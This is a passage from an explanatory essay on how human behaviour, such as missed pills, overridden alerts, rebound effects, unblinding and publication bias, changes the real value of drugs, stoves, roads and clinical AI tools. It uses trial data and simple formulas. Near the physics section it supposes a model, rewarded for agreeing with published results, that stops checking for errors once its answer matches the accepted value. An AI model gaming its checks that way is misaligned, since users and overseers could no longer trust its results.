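The usual remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, whether or not they took it. A human-blind model could follow that rule without knowing why people skip pills. The comparison is fair, but the people who didn't take the drug dilute the measured effect. To estimate the effect in people who take the drug, the analyst has to know what else differs between them and those who don't. Marrazzo and colleagues adjusted their gel comparison for age, marriage and similar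 characteristics, and the apparent protection remained. But they could not measure how often each woman was exposed to HIV, which they considered the most important difference.

### A drug for people who miss pills

After VOICE, Marrazzo and colleagues suggested that products which did not need daily use, such as injections or vaginal rings, might suit some women better. That changes the properties a chemist should look for in a molecule. After the last dose, the level of a typical drug in the blood halves at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is its half-life, h. If the level starts at C₀ and the drug protects people until the level falls to C_min, protection lasts for

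T = h × log₂(C₀ / C_min).

A drug that starts at 16 times the minimum necessary level (C_min) and has a half-life of one day protects for four days. If a chemist made it twice as potent, C_min would halve and protection would last five days. Doubling the half-life instead would extend protection to eight days. Neither change matters to someone who takes a pill every day, but with the longer half-life the drug could still protect someone who often misses a week. A chemist who assumed perfect adherence would have no reason to look for a longer half-life.

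*The Use of Nonhuman Primate Models for Advancing HIV PrEP* describes lenacapavir, a drug that works at picomolar concentrations (trillionths of a mole per litre) and has physical properties that allow an injection every six months. Each injection leaves a 927 mg deposit under the skin that slowly releases the drug, at about 5 mg a day. Six months of the pills from FEM-PrEP would contain about 91 g of drug, far too much to inject. To replace a daily pill with two injections a year, chemists therefore needed a molecule that was both much more potent and longer-lasting.

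Drug resistance, as well as missed pills, was a reason to develop lenacapavir. *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir* reports that the European Union first authorised it in 2022 to treat people whose HIV was resistant to several other drugs.

The PURPOSE 1 trial then tested lenacapavir for HIV prevention in 5,338 girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 who received it caught HIV. Of the 1,068 given the same pill as in FEM-PrEP, 16 caught HIV. Of the 2,136 given a newer daily pill, 39 did, and their infection rate was not significantly lower than the rate the researchers estimated for women taking nothing.

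Every participant received both injections and pills, one real and the other a placebo, so the trial also compared two kinds of adherence in the same people. More than 90% came for their injections on time. But when the researchers tested a sample of women in the two groups with real pills, most had drug levels that matched fewer than two pills a week, and adherence fell as the trial went on. Women who took at least two of the newer pills a week had 89% lower odds of infection than women who took fewer. The Coronary Drug Project is a reason not to attribute all of that difference to the drug, but the difference does suggest that the pills worked in women who took them.

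People can still stop using a drug given by injection. If 10% of users failed to return for their next injection each time, about a third would have stopped within two years.

The FDA approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention in June 2025, and a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended it the following month. It was the first HIV prevention product to reach richer and poorer countries in the same year, according to *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) by the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In late November, the Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) reported that the first generic version had reached Zambia, and that deliveries were due in Uganda within days and in Zimbabwe in early 2027.

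Even with a supply of lenacapavir, it is unclear who will get it. Ruprecht (2026), in *The drug lenacapavir is a mighty weapon against HIV*, reported doubts about whether the injections would reach the areas that need them most. Idrees, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on PURPOSE-1 and PURPOSE-2 trials of lenacapavir*, note that PrEP of all kinds had reached about 3.5 million people, only 16.5% of the United Nations' target of 21.2 million users by 2025. The dilution formula applies here too. Even a perfect drug that reached a sixth of its intended users could directly prevent only about a sixth of the infections in that group, if everyone in it had the same risk.

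### Correct warnings that doctors override

Doctors' behaviour can likewise make a correct recommendation less effective. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. The upper figure is close to the override rate for infusion pumps.

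Suppose a program correctly detects 100 dangerous prescriptions a year, and doctors override 90% of its warnings, correct or not. The program then prevents ten of those prescriptions. If an engineer improved it to detect 110, it would prevent one more. If the engineer instead removed enough false alarms that doctors overrode only half of the warnings, it would prevent 50 while still detecting 100. A human-blind model asked to improve the program would probably work on detection instead of false alarms.

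Doctors may also fail to benefit from a good diagnosis. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult a language model scored 76% on a set of diagnostic cases, while doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Most of that advantage disappeared when doctors had to decide what to ask the model and whether to believe its answer.

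### What patients leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

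When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming a condition.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of cases, well below their score on the written scenarios. Participants had often not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out something important, and participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those.

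The second loss was larger, because participants often did not use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants gave a correct final answer 39% of the time, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

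These results help explain why a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that a model can help patients. An exam question includes the onset of the headache, the stiff neck and the patient's past illnesses because somebody has already asked about them, understood the answers and decided which ones mattered. A real patient may mention only the headache, and Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored under 20%.

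The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing but was still a poor substitute for the public, so giving a system general knowledge of people may not be enough to solve this problem.

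The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real symptoms might try harder or panic. The three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

None of the three models was human-blind, so the experiment cannot show how such a model would perform. It would presumably be worse at noticing that a patient had left something out. Developers could give it a fixed list of questions, like those telephone health line staff use, which might prevent much of the first loss. But patients also have to answer truthfully. The women in VOICE reported 88% adherence even when they answered questions on a computer instead of from an interviewer.

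### Medical problems without a patient in them

Much of medicine can be done without any of this knowledge. To predict how tightly a drug binds to its target, a chemist needs the structures of the two molecules and the conditions around them. The usual measure is the dissociation constant K_d, the concentration of free drug at which half the target molecules have drug attached. It is related to the energy of binding by

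ΔG = RT × ln K_d,

where R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, going from nanomolar to picomolar binding takes about 4.3 kilocalories per mole. That figure is the same whether patients take the drug every day or throw it away.

A program can measure a tumour's growth from scans alone. If a round tumour grows from 10 mm to 12.6 mm across, for example, its volume has doubled. Diagnosis from images is harder to separate from clinicians' behaviour, because hospitals decide which patients to scan and how. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's X-rays than in the others', so a network could improve its score by identifying the hospital instead of the disease.

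Choosing a dosing schedule depends partly on knowledge of patient behaviour. A human-blind model could use the half-life formula to calculate how long protection lasts after a missed dose, but someone would have to supply data on how often people miss doses and for how long. For lenacapavir, a short specification might have been enough. A chemist could have asked for a molecule that blocks HIV for 26 weeks after an injection of no more than 3 mL, and a model could have worked on that request without information about why anyone wanted it.

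## How users' responses change the value of a technology

Many technologies, like drugs, are worth less when people don't use them as intended. An engineer can measure how much fuel a heater saves on a test bench, but its value to a town also depends on how many people install it, whether they maintain it, and what they do once heating costs less. The heater design that saves the most fuel in tests can therefore turn out to be the least valuable to the town.

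A simple formula separates these effects:

realised saving = s × u × c × (1 − r).

Here s is the technical saving measured in bench tests, u is uptake (the share of people who adopt the technology), and c is the share of the saving that remains given how they use and maintain it over the years. The rebound effect, r, is the part of an expected saving lost because people use a service more when it is cheaper or more efficient.

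Suppose a new heater burns 30% less fuel than the old kind in bench tests, 60% of households install it, and all of them use it correctly. Because heating is now cheaper, they keep their rooms warmer and lose 20% of the saving. The town's fuel use for heating then falls by 0.30 × 0.60 × 1 × 0.80 = 14.4%, less than half the bench figure. A plainer heater that saved only 20% in bench tests would achieve the same reduction if 90% of households installed it and also lost 20% of the saving to warmer rooms. If poor maintenance then reduced the first heater's savings by 30% and the plainer one's by 5%, the town would save 10.1% with the first heater and 13.7% with the plainer one, the reverse of their ranking in bench tests.

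The four factors are not really independent. A household that doubts a heater's value is less likely to install it and less likely to clean it.

### Stoves that worked in the laboratory

Many poor households cook over wood or dung, and the smoke harms their health. In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) tested a stove meant to reduce this harm, which cost about $12.50. It was made mostly of mud, with an enclosed fire, a chimney and room for two pots. In laboratory tests it used less wood and let less smoke into the room. To get those results at home, a family had to repair cracks, clear the chimney regularly and cover the second opening when only one pot was on the stove.

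Gram Vikas, a well-regarded charity in the Indian state of Orissa, offered the stove to 2,575 households in 44 villages. Each household paid about 75 cents and supplied the mud and some labour. A public lottery in each village decided who would get a stove first, so the researchers could compare winners with households still waiting. The researchers followed the families for four years.

| Difference between winners and the others | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
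|---|---|---|---|
| Had the new stove (percentage points) | 65 | 44 | 72 |
| Had one in good condition (percentage points) | 36 | 29 | 43 |
| Extra meals a week on a clean stove in good condition | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Carbon monoxide in the main cook's breath | −7.5% | +1% | +1% |

Families cooked about 14 meals a week, so even in the first year they cooked most of them on the old stove. Use of the new stoves recovered in the fourth year because Gram Vikas repaired and rebuilt many of them. Carbon monoxide did not fall again, which counts against the idea that declining use explains everything. But the measurements were too imprecise to rule out another drop of 7.5%, and even the first-year drop was only marginally significant.

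Hanna and colleagues found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or any other health measure, and no fall in the amount of wood people burned. Limited and improper use of the stoves may explain this. Over the whole study, winners cooked an extra 3.1 meals a week on a clean stove in good condition, or 22% of the total, and only about 60% of people with a good stove reported using it properly. By the formula, a stove that saved 30% of the wood in a laboratory would save about 0.30 × 0.22 × 0.60 = 4% at home. The trial's margin of error ran from a 6% fall in wood use to a 9% rise, so the trial could not have detected a saving that small.

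Asking the owners would have given a more favourable picture of the stove. Of those who had one, 89% would have recommended it, and more than 60% of households believed that it used less wood. But based on how families behaved, Hanna and colleagues concluded that they did not value the stoves enough to maintain them. The families' judgement may have been sensible, since winners had to make 45% more repairs and got little in return.

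An earlier trial in Guatemala, called RESPIRE, controlled users' behaviour much more tightly. Its stoves cost $100 to $150, and field workers inspected them every week and arranged repairs. Women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60%. The contrast suggests that the Orissa stoves may have failed because of how people used them, and that a stove people actually used might make them healthier.

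### When people did use the stove

The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) trial tested that conclusion. Researchers gave about 1,600 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda a gas stove, with free deliveries of fuel until the baby's first birthday. A similar number kept cooking mainly with wood, dung or crop waste. Temperature sensors on the old stoves recorded whether anyone still lit them, and if so, a field worker encouraged the family to go back to gas. According to *Fidelity and adherence to a liquefied petroleum gas stove and fuel intervention*, the typical household lit its old stove on only 0.4% of monitored days.

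*Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Blood* (Peel, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers older women in some of the same households. The women's median exposure to fine particles was 27.8 micrograms per cubic metre with gas and 68.1 without it, a difference of 59%. But their systolic blood pressure was only 0.56 mmHg lower with gas, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.19 lower to 1.07 higher. The trial found no clear benefit to blood pressure, and its results make a large one unlikely.

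The babies did not clearly benefit either. *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter (PM2·5), carbon monoxide* gives an average birth weight of 2,921 g with gas and 2,898 g without. After adjustment, the difference was 19.5 g, which could easily be chance. Gas did not significantly reduce infant pneumonia or stunted growth, the trial's other two main outcomes.

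Behaviour was therefore not the only obstacle. The air may still have been too dirty, since 27.8 micrograms is more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline for a yearly average. Decades of smoke may also have done damage that 18 months of cleaner air could not undo, although Peel and colleagues point out that blood pressure seems to fall soon after people stop smoking. The stoves may have come too late to help the pregnancies, since the women were typically about 18 weeks pregnant when they received them, according to *Fidelity and Adherence to a Liquefied Petroleum Gas Stove and Fuel Intervention*.

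HAPIN raised u and c almost to 1, but s was small when the researchers measured health instead of smoke. How the body responds to smoke is a question of physiology, so a human-blind model would be at no disadvantage in answering it compared with a model that knew all about cooks. A charity also could not count on repeating HAPIN's levels of use. *Exposure Contrasts of Women Aged 40–79 Years* warns that the same fall in exposure might be hard to achieve without free fuel and regular encouragement.

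### Roads that fill up

People used the Orissa stoves too little, but they can also cancel a benefit by using something more. A city that widens its highways hopes to reduce congestion. If the number of cars stayed the same, it would. In a standard formula from the former US Bureau of Public Roads, a trip takes

t = t₀ × [1 + 0.15 × (v/k)⁴],

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, v is the traffic and k is the road's capacity. With traffic 20% above capacity, the trip takes 31% longer than on an empty road. Adding 10% to the capacity would cut the delay to 21%.

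But adding road capacity also increases traffic. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) found that a 1% increase in the length of interstate highway lanes in American cities leads to about 1% more driving on those highways, an elasticity of about 1. In the example, v rises by 10% along with k, so the ratio between them does not change and the delay stays at 31%.

Cities with more highways could have more traffic simply because planners build roads where they expect cars. To separate cause from effect, Duranton and Turner used instrumental variables, which rely on something that influenced how much road a city got but has no other connection with how much its people drive today. They used three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railway network at the end of the 19th century, and the routes of early expeditions across the continent. The 19th-century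 railway builders could not have been responding to modern traffic, but highway builders often followed the same routes. If cities that got more highway because of those routes also have more driving, the roads probably caused it. However, an old railway may have shaped a city in other ways that still affect driving, such as its size, so Duranton and Turner also had to allow for differences in population and geography.

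The extra driving came from current residents, commercial traffic and people moving to the city. Little of it was diverted from other types of road. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport reduced driving, presumably because when some drivers switch to public transport, others take the road space they leave.

*The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, a City Observatory commentary on this research, describes similar later findings from Japan and Europe. The result for Japan was nearly identical, and a study of the 545 largest European cities by three researchers in Barcelona again put the elasticity at about 1. The Barcelona researchers found considerably less extra traffic in cities that charge drivers to use the roads, so the response depends on price.

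A wider road can still be worth building because people value the additional trips, but a planner who justified it by shorter delays would be wrong. A human-blind model would make this mistake if it treated current traffic as fixed, as the solver treated demand in the transit example. The mistake would be hard to spot because every number in the traffic table would be correct on the day the road opened.

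### How much of a saving comes back

Economists have argued for much longer about the same kind of response to energy efficiency. Suppose a new engine cuts fuel use per mile by 25%, and a 1% fall in the cost of driving makes people drive about 0.2% more. Driving then rises by a factor of 0.75^(−0.2), or about 5.9%, and fuel use falls to 0.75 × 1.059 = 79.4% of its original level. The saving is about 20.6% instead of 25%, so the rebound, the share of the expected saving that is lost, is about 18%. If driving responded five times as strongly, with an elasticity of 1, there would be no saving.

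This is a direct rebound, in which people use more of the service that became cheaper. Estimates for cars and home heating in rich countries are mostly between 10% and 30%. A driver who saves money on petrol may also spend it on a flight, which is an indirect rebound. Across 43 studies of households, the two kinds together average about 41 to 52%.

*How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) adds the effects on the rest of the economy, such as changes in the energy that firms use to produce other goods. These are much harder to measure because researchers cannot randomly assign efficient engines to half the world's economies, as a charity can assign stoves by lottery. They have to rely on economic models or on historical data, in which efficiency, income and energy use have often risen together.

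At the high end, William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865, writing about coal, that greater efficiency increases total energy use. Economists call this "backfire", and researchers have argued for and against it in recent decades (Stern, *The rebound effect*, 2025). In 2021 Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated from American data that the economy-wide rebound was around 100% after four years, which would leave almost no saving. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021) and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings, and that many of the models used for global energy forecasts leave out much of it.

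Kenneth Gillingham and three other economists had argued the opposite in a 2013 *Nature* article, "The rebound effect is overplayed". They put the direct effect at 5 to 30% and the total at no more than 60%, and objected to people using rebound as an excuse not to save energy. They also thought that people who claimed backfire were blaming more efficient machines for growth in energy use, much of which would have happened anyway as people got richer.

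A rebound of 55% would fit both Brockway's "more than half" and Gillingham's limit of 60%, and it would still leave nearly half the saving. The two sides disagree mainly about values near or above 100%, where the evidence depends heavily on the method. Estimates for industry have the same problem. A review by Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy (2026) collected 17 studies of rebound from industrial efficiency and grouped each sector's estimates by the type of model that produced them.

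For the town with the new heaters, a rebound of 10% would give a saving of 16.2%, while 55% would give 8.1%. A planner could accept that uncertainty when choosing between two heaters with similar running costs, because the rebound would probably be similar for both. The uncertainty matters much more when the planner has to decide whether efficiency alone will meet an emissions target.

### The same tool, introduced in two ways

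The value of software also depends on whether people use it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a patient's visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice, and red for a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically.

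Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits. The rate was similar for clinicians whose warnings the software recorded but did not display, so seeing the warnings made little difference.

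Penda made the software faster, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of warnings left unresolved fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% in the group without it. Doctors who did not know which visits had involved the tool then rated a sample of the records. According to their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors and 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors than the others during the first month, and 12.7% and 16.0% fewer after Penda's changes.

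The language model was the same throughout, so the improvement probably came from how Penda introduced it. But the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. Penda also changed the software and coached the staff at around the same time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. OpenAI paid for the study and employed some of its authors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate randomised trial that followed in Penda's clinics later in 2025, with no added incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%.

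Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. However, experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records as better when clinicians had the tool.

Weaker encouragement may be one reason patients did no better. Another possible reason is that about 98% of them had no treatment failure with or without the tool, so preventing some mistakes could not change the overall failure rate much. The earlier study supports the second explanation. Even with all the coaching, Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how many patients said they were not feeling better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without). As with the gas stoves, getting people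 to use a technology did not guarantee better health.

### What a human-blind model could still work out

A human-blind model would probably have tried to improve AI Consult by choosing the language model with the best medical answers. Penda prioritized speed over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because it is awkward for clinicians to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment to the patient. Similarly, a human-blind model would tend to rank stoves by laboratory efficiency. It would have no reason to predict that families would keep cooking on the old stove out of habit, or that a lower running cost would change how much people heat their homes.

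The model could still calculate the energy balance. Heating 5 kg of water from 20°C to boiling takes about 1,680 kilojoules. If dry wood holds 16,000 kilojoules per kilogram, a stove that passes 15% of the heat to the pot burns 0.70 kg, and one that passes 25% burns 0.42 kg. The model could also add up the cost of materials, such as the $12.50 for a stove in Orissa. But only 59% of the additional stoves there were in good condition on average, so each stove in good condition cost about $21. The $21 figure depends on what other people decide to do, as does the price of land for a chip factory.

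The model could also use the formula in reverse. If one heater saves 30% and another saves 20%, the first is better only if its value of u × c × (1 − r) is more than two-thirds of the second's. Calculating that threshold takes no knowledge of households, and a planner could then run a pilot to find out whether the heaters meet it. The pilot would have to run long enough to show whether early benefits last. Hanna and colleagues remark that if they had stopped after a year, they would have projected the first-year drop in carbon monoxide several years ahead.

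## People as subjects, observers and authors in scientific experiments

In a pilot study of a new heater, the people who try it are the subjects of an experiment. They can distort the results, and so can the people who take the measurements and write up the findings. Much of scientific method exists to limit these distortions, and physicists use some of it even when studying electrons.

### Patients who can tell what they took

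People who join a drug trial often get better even if the drug does nothing. Many volunteer when they feel worst and would have improved anyway. Others feel better, or report that they do, because they expect to improve. Researchers therefore give a control group a placebo, an inactive treatment that looks like the real one, and subtract that group's improvement from the drug group's. Expectation may be a fairly small part of what they subtract. In a 2010 review of about 200 trials that compared placebos with no treatment, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche concluded that placebos have no important clinical effects in general, but can influence what patients report, especially about pain and nausea.

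The subtraction works only if both groups have the same expectations. In a simple model,

observed difference = d + e × (p₁ − p₀),

where d is the drug's own effect and e is the extra improvement people report because they believe they took it. The shares of the drug group and the placebo group who believe this are p₁ and p₀. Blinding means keeping participants, staff or analysts from knowing who received which treatment. If it succeeds, p₁ equals p₀ and e drops out of the result, however large it is. A human-blind model could then analyse the trial without knowing anything about expectation. If blinding fails, someone has to estimate e.

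Blinding fails badly with MDMA (ecstasy). Lykos Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve MDMA, combined with psychotherapy, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In its two main trials, 194 people received psychotherapy that included three sessions on either MDMA or an inert placebo. Interviewers then scored their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 80. In the second trial, scores fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo, a difference of 8.9. The difference in the first trial was 11.9.

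The FDA (2024) told its outside advisers in a briefing document that such studies are nearly impossible to blind. At the agency's request, Lykos had asked participants at the end of the second trial what they thought they had taken. Of those who answered, 49 of the 52 on MDMA and 33 of the 44 on placebo guessed correctly. Nine of those on placebo thought they had taken MDMA. The shares who thought they had taken MDMA give p₁ = 0.94 and p₀ = 0.20 in the formula, so about three-quarters of any expectation effect would have remained in the result.

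The bias e would have to be about 12 points to explain the whole 8.9 points. That is not much less than the placebo group's entire improvement, so a smaller bias is easier to believe. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which participants who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. In the second MDMA trial, that would be a bias of about 7 points, which would account for 5.2 of the 8.9 points and leave 3.7 for the drug itself. But most of the trials in that review tested acupuncture, which may be a poor guide to MDMA. Lykos also used independent interviewers who did not know which treatment each participant had received, although they still had to rely on the participants' accounts of their symptoms.

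Participants answered the survey after treatment, and 87% of those on MDMA gave a positive mental or emotional effect as a reason for their guess. Some may have inferred from their recovery that they had taken the drug. A very effective drug would produce many correct guesses for this reason alone, so the guesses do not prove that expectation caused the improvement. According to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA therapy, asks for another Phase III trial*, Lykos thought it very unlikely that unblinding could explain the effect.

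People who suspect they are on placebo also have less reason to stay. Across the two trials, 15 of the 95 people on placebo missed the final assessment, compared with 4 of the 99 on MDMA. The applicant tested how much this mattered with a tipping-point analysis, which fills in the missing scores for the drug group and makes them steadily worse until the result stops being significant. The FDA considered the result robust. A human-blind model could do the same calculation, though it might not predict that disappointment would make people in one group more likely to leave.

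A follow-up at least six months later found that the difference between the groups had lasted. The FDA's reviewers thought this might point to a real drug effect, but they did not know how long the effects of expectation last in a chronic illness. About a quarter of the participants did not join the follow-up, and in both groups their scores at the end of the trial had been about 10 points worse than those of the participants who did. Some of those who joined had taken MDMA or ketamine since the trial.

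The FDA refused the application in August 2024. Its reasons became public in September 2025, when the FDA (2025) released its letter to the company. It gave three:

- The company had trained staff not to record "positive" effects such as euphoria as adverse events, so the FDA could not judge how long the drug impaired people or how likely they were to abuse it.
- The company had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond 18 weeks.
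- About 40% of participants had used MDMA before, compared with 16 to 21% of Americans with moderate or severe mental illness. Previous users may not be typical of patients, and they are more likely to recognise the drug and expect it to help.

Unblinding therefore contributed to the third reason for refusal but was not a separate reason. The FDA had agreed to a placebo-controlled design knowing that participants might work out which treatment they had received, and the protocols had allowed previous MDMA users to enrol. These facts lend some support to the complaint in Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025), but they do not make the trials easier to interpret.

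The company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, has resubmitted its application without running a new phase 3 trial, according to HCPLive (2026). Regulators elsewhere have been more willing to accept the drug. Euronews reported in September that New Zealand had approved MDMA for PTSD (*New Zealand approves party-drug MDMA for treating patients with PTSD*, 2026).

### One patient, two doctors

Lykos kept its interviewers blind because doctors can see improvement where they hope to find it. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, published in 1994, two neurologists examined each patient, but only one knew which treatment the patient had received. The neurologists who knew saw a benefit from one of the treatments, while the others saw none.

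Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* summarises their results for outcomes that require judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had improved, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio below 1 favoured the new treatment, so where blinded assessors' results gave 0.80, unblinded assessors' would give about 0.51. On numerical scales, unblinded assessors' estimates of the benefit were 0.23 standard deviations larger. For the time until an event, their hazard ratios were 0.73 times the blinded ones.

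The last figure excludes a group of trials that compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form for an eye infection. In those trials, the unblinded assessors favoured the old treatment. A model that corrected every unblinded result by a fixed percentage would have made these results less accurate, because the direction of the bias depends on what the assessors believed.

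In 2020 Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, published MetaBLIND, a much larger study that found no average effect of blinding. They compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, each combining several trials of the same question, for a total of 1,153 trials. For unblinded assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.86, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.09.

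In Hróbjartsson's earlier comparisons, the patients and the treatment were the same, so almost the only difference was what the assessor knew. But few trials use two sets of assessors, and researchers may be most likely to do so when they expect bias. MetaBLIND covered far more trials, but an unblinded trial may also differ from a blinded one in its size, its patients or the quality of its staff, and these differences can hide a bias or look like one. Published reports are often unclear about who was blind, which would blur the comparison further. MetaBLIND's interval also includes both no bias and the 0.64 from the earlier work.

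Observer bias does occur when outcomes require judgement, but readers who know only that a trial was unblinded can tell little about how wrong its result is. Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that researchers keep using blinding until someone had replicated their study.

Other comparisons between separate trials have produced conflicting results, and Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the evidence as inconsistent. In dentistry, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found that benefits were 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that did not blind both patients and assessors. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower when participants knew their treatment, but that unblinded assessors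 made no difference. Participants' knowledge may have mattered more because patients usually have to mention a side effect before anyone can record it.

### An answer the physicist cannot see

Physicists' expectations can influence their measurements. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a common mistake. Physicists compare a new result with the accepted value and, if the two disagree, look for errors in their analysis. They usually find some, and they stop looking when the result agrees.

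Suppose the accepted value of a quantity is 100 but the true value is 103. An analysis contains one error that adds 4 and another that subtracts 3, so the first result is 104. The physicist finds the error that added 4, gets 100 and publishes. The correction was legitimate, but the result is wrong because the physicist stopped looking for errors once it matched the accepted value.

One early safeguard was to leave out a number needed for the final calculation. When Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the 1930s, his result depended on an angle in the apparatus. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* recounts that he did not measure that angle accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

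Modern experiments can do the same in software, with a method that *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes:

1. The program picks a fixed random number, say 37.2, and hides it from the analysts.
2. It adds this number to every final result, so the analysts in the example would see 141.2 instead of 104.
3. The analysts look for errors without knowing whether they are getting closer to the accepted value. They can still compare results from two halves of the data, because the hidden number cancels when they subtract one from the other.
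4. When they are satisfied, they agree to accept the answer without changing any step of the analysis.
5. The program subtracts the 37.2.

Some evidence suggests that physicists need this. If measurements are independent and their error estimates are accurate, about a third should miss the true value by more than one standard deviation. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* notes that some important measurements from two particle colliders agreed with each other and with theory far too well.

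*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) is more sceptical. It discusses four quantities whose measured values clustered around earlier averages and then jumped. The jumps coincided with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that experimenters had changed their technique. The older experiments could have agreed because they shared a flaw, without any bias. Blinding can also make errors harder to find and prevent physicists from studying unexpected events in the hidden part of the data. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) argues that the case for blinding is strongest when researchers already disagree about the answer.

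A human-blind model could make the same mistake without any concern for its reputation. If it had learned the accepted value from physics papers and its developers rewarded it for agreeing with published results, it would stop looking for errors once its result reached 100. Removing psychology from its training data would not prevent this, because it would still learn the accepted value from the physics papers.

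### What gets into print

The papers such a model learned from also depend on what their authors chose to report and what journals chose to publish. Significant results are easier to publish, and an author's career can depend on publications. A significant result is one that would be unlikely, usually with a probability below 5%, if there were no real effect. This doesn't mean that 95% of significant findings are true, though a reader who didn't know about the selection might assume so.

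John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, showed why this is wrong in a 2005 essay, "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False". Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses that researchers test, W the power of a study (its chance of detecting a real effect) and α the significance threshold. The share of positive findings that are true is then

W × R / (W × R + α).

With R = 0.1, W = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05), or 50%. For example, if researchers test 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, they get 50 positive results from each group.

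Ioannidis then added a bias term, u, for the share of would-be negative results that researchers nevertheless report as positive. They might try several analyses and keep the one that worked, or switch to a different outcome. With bias, the formula becomes

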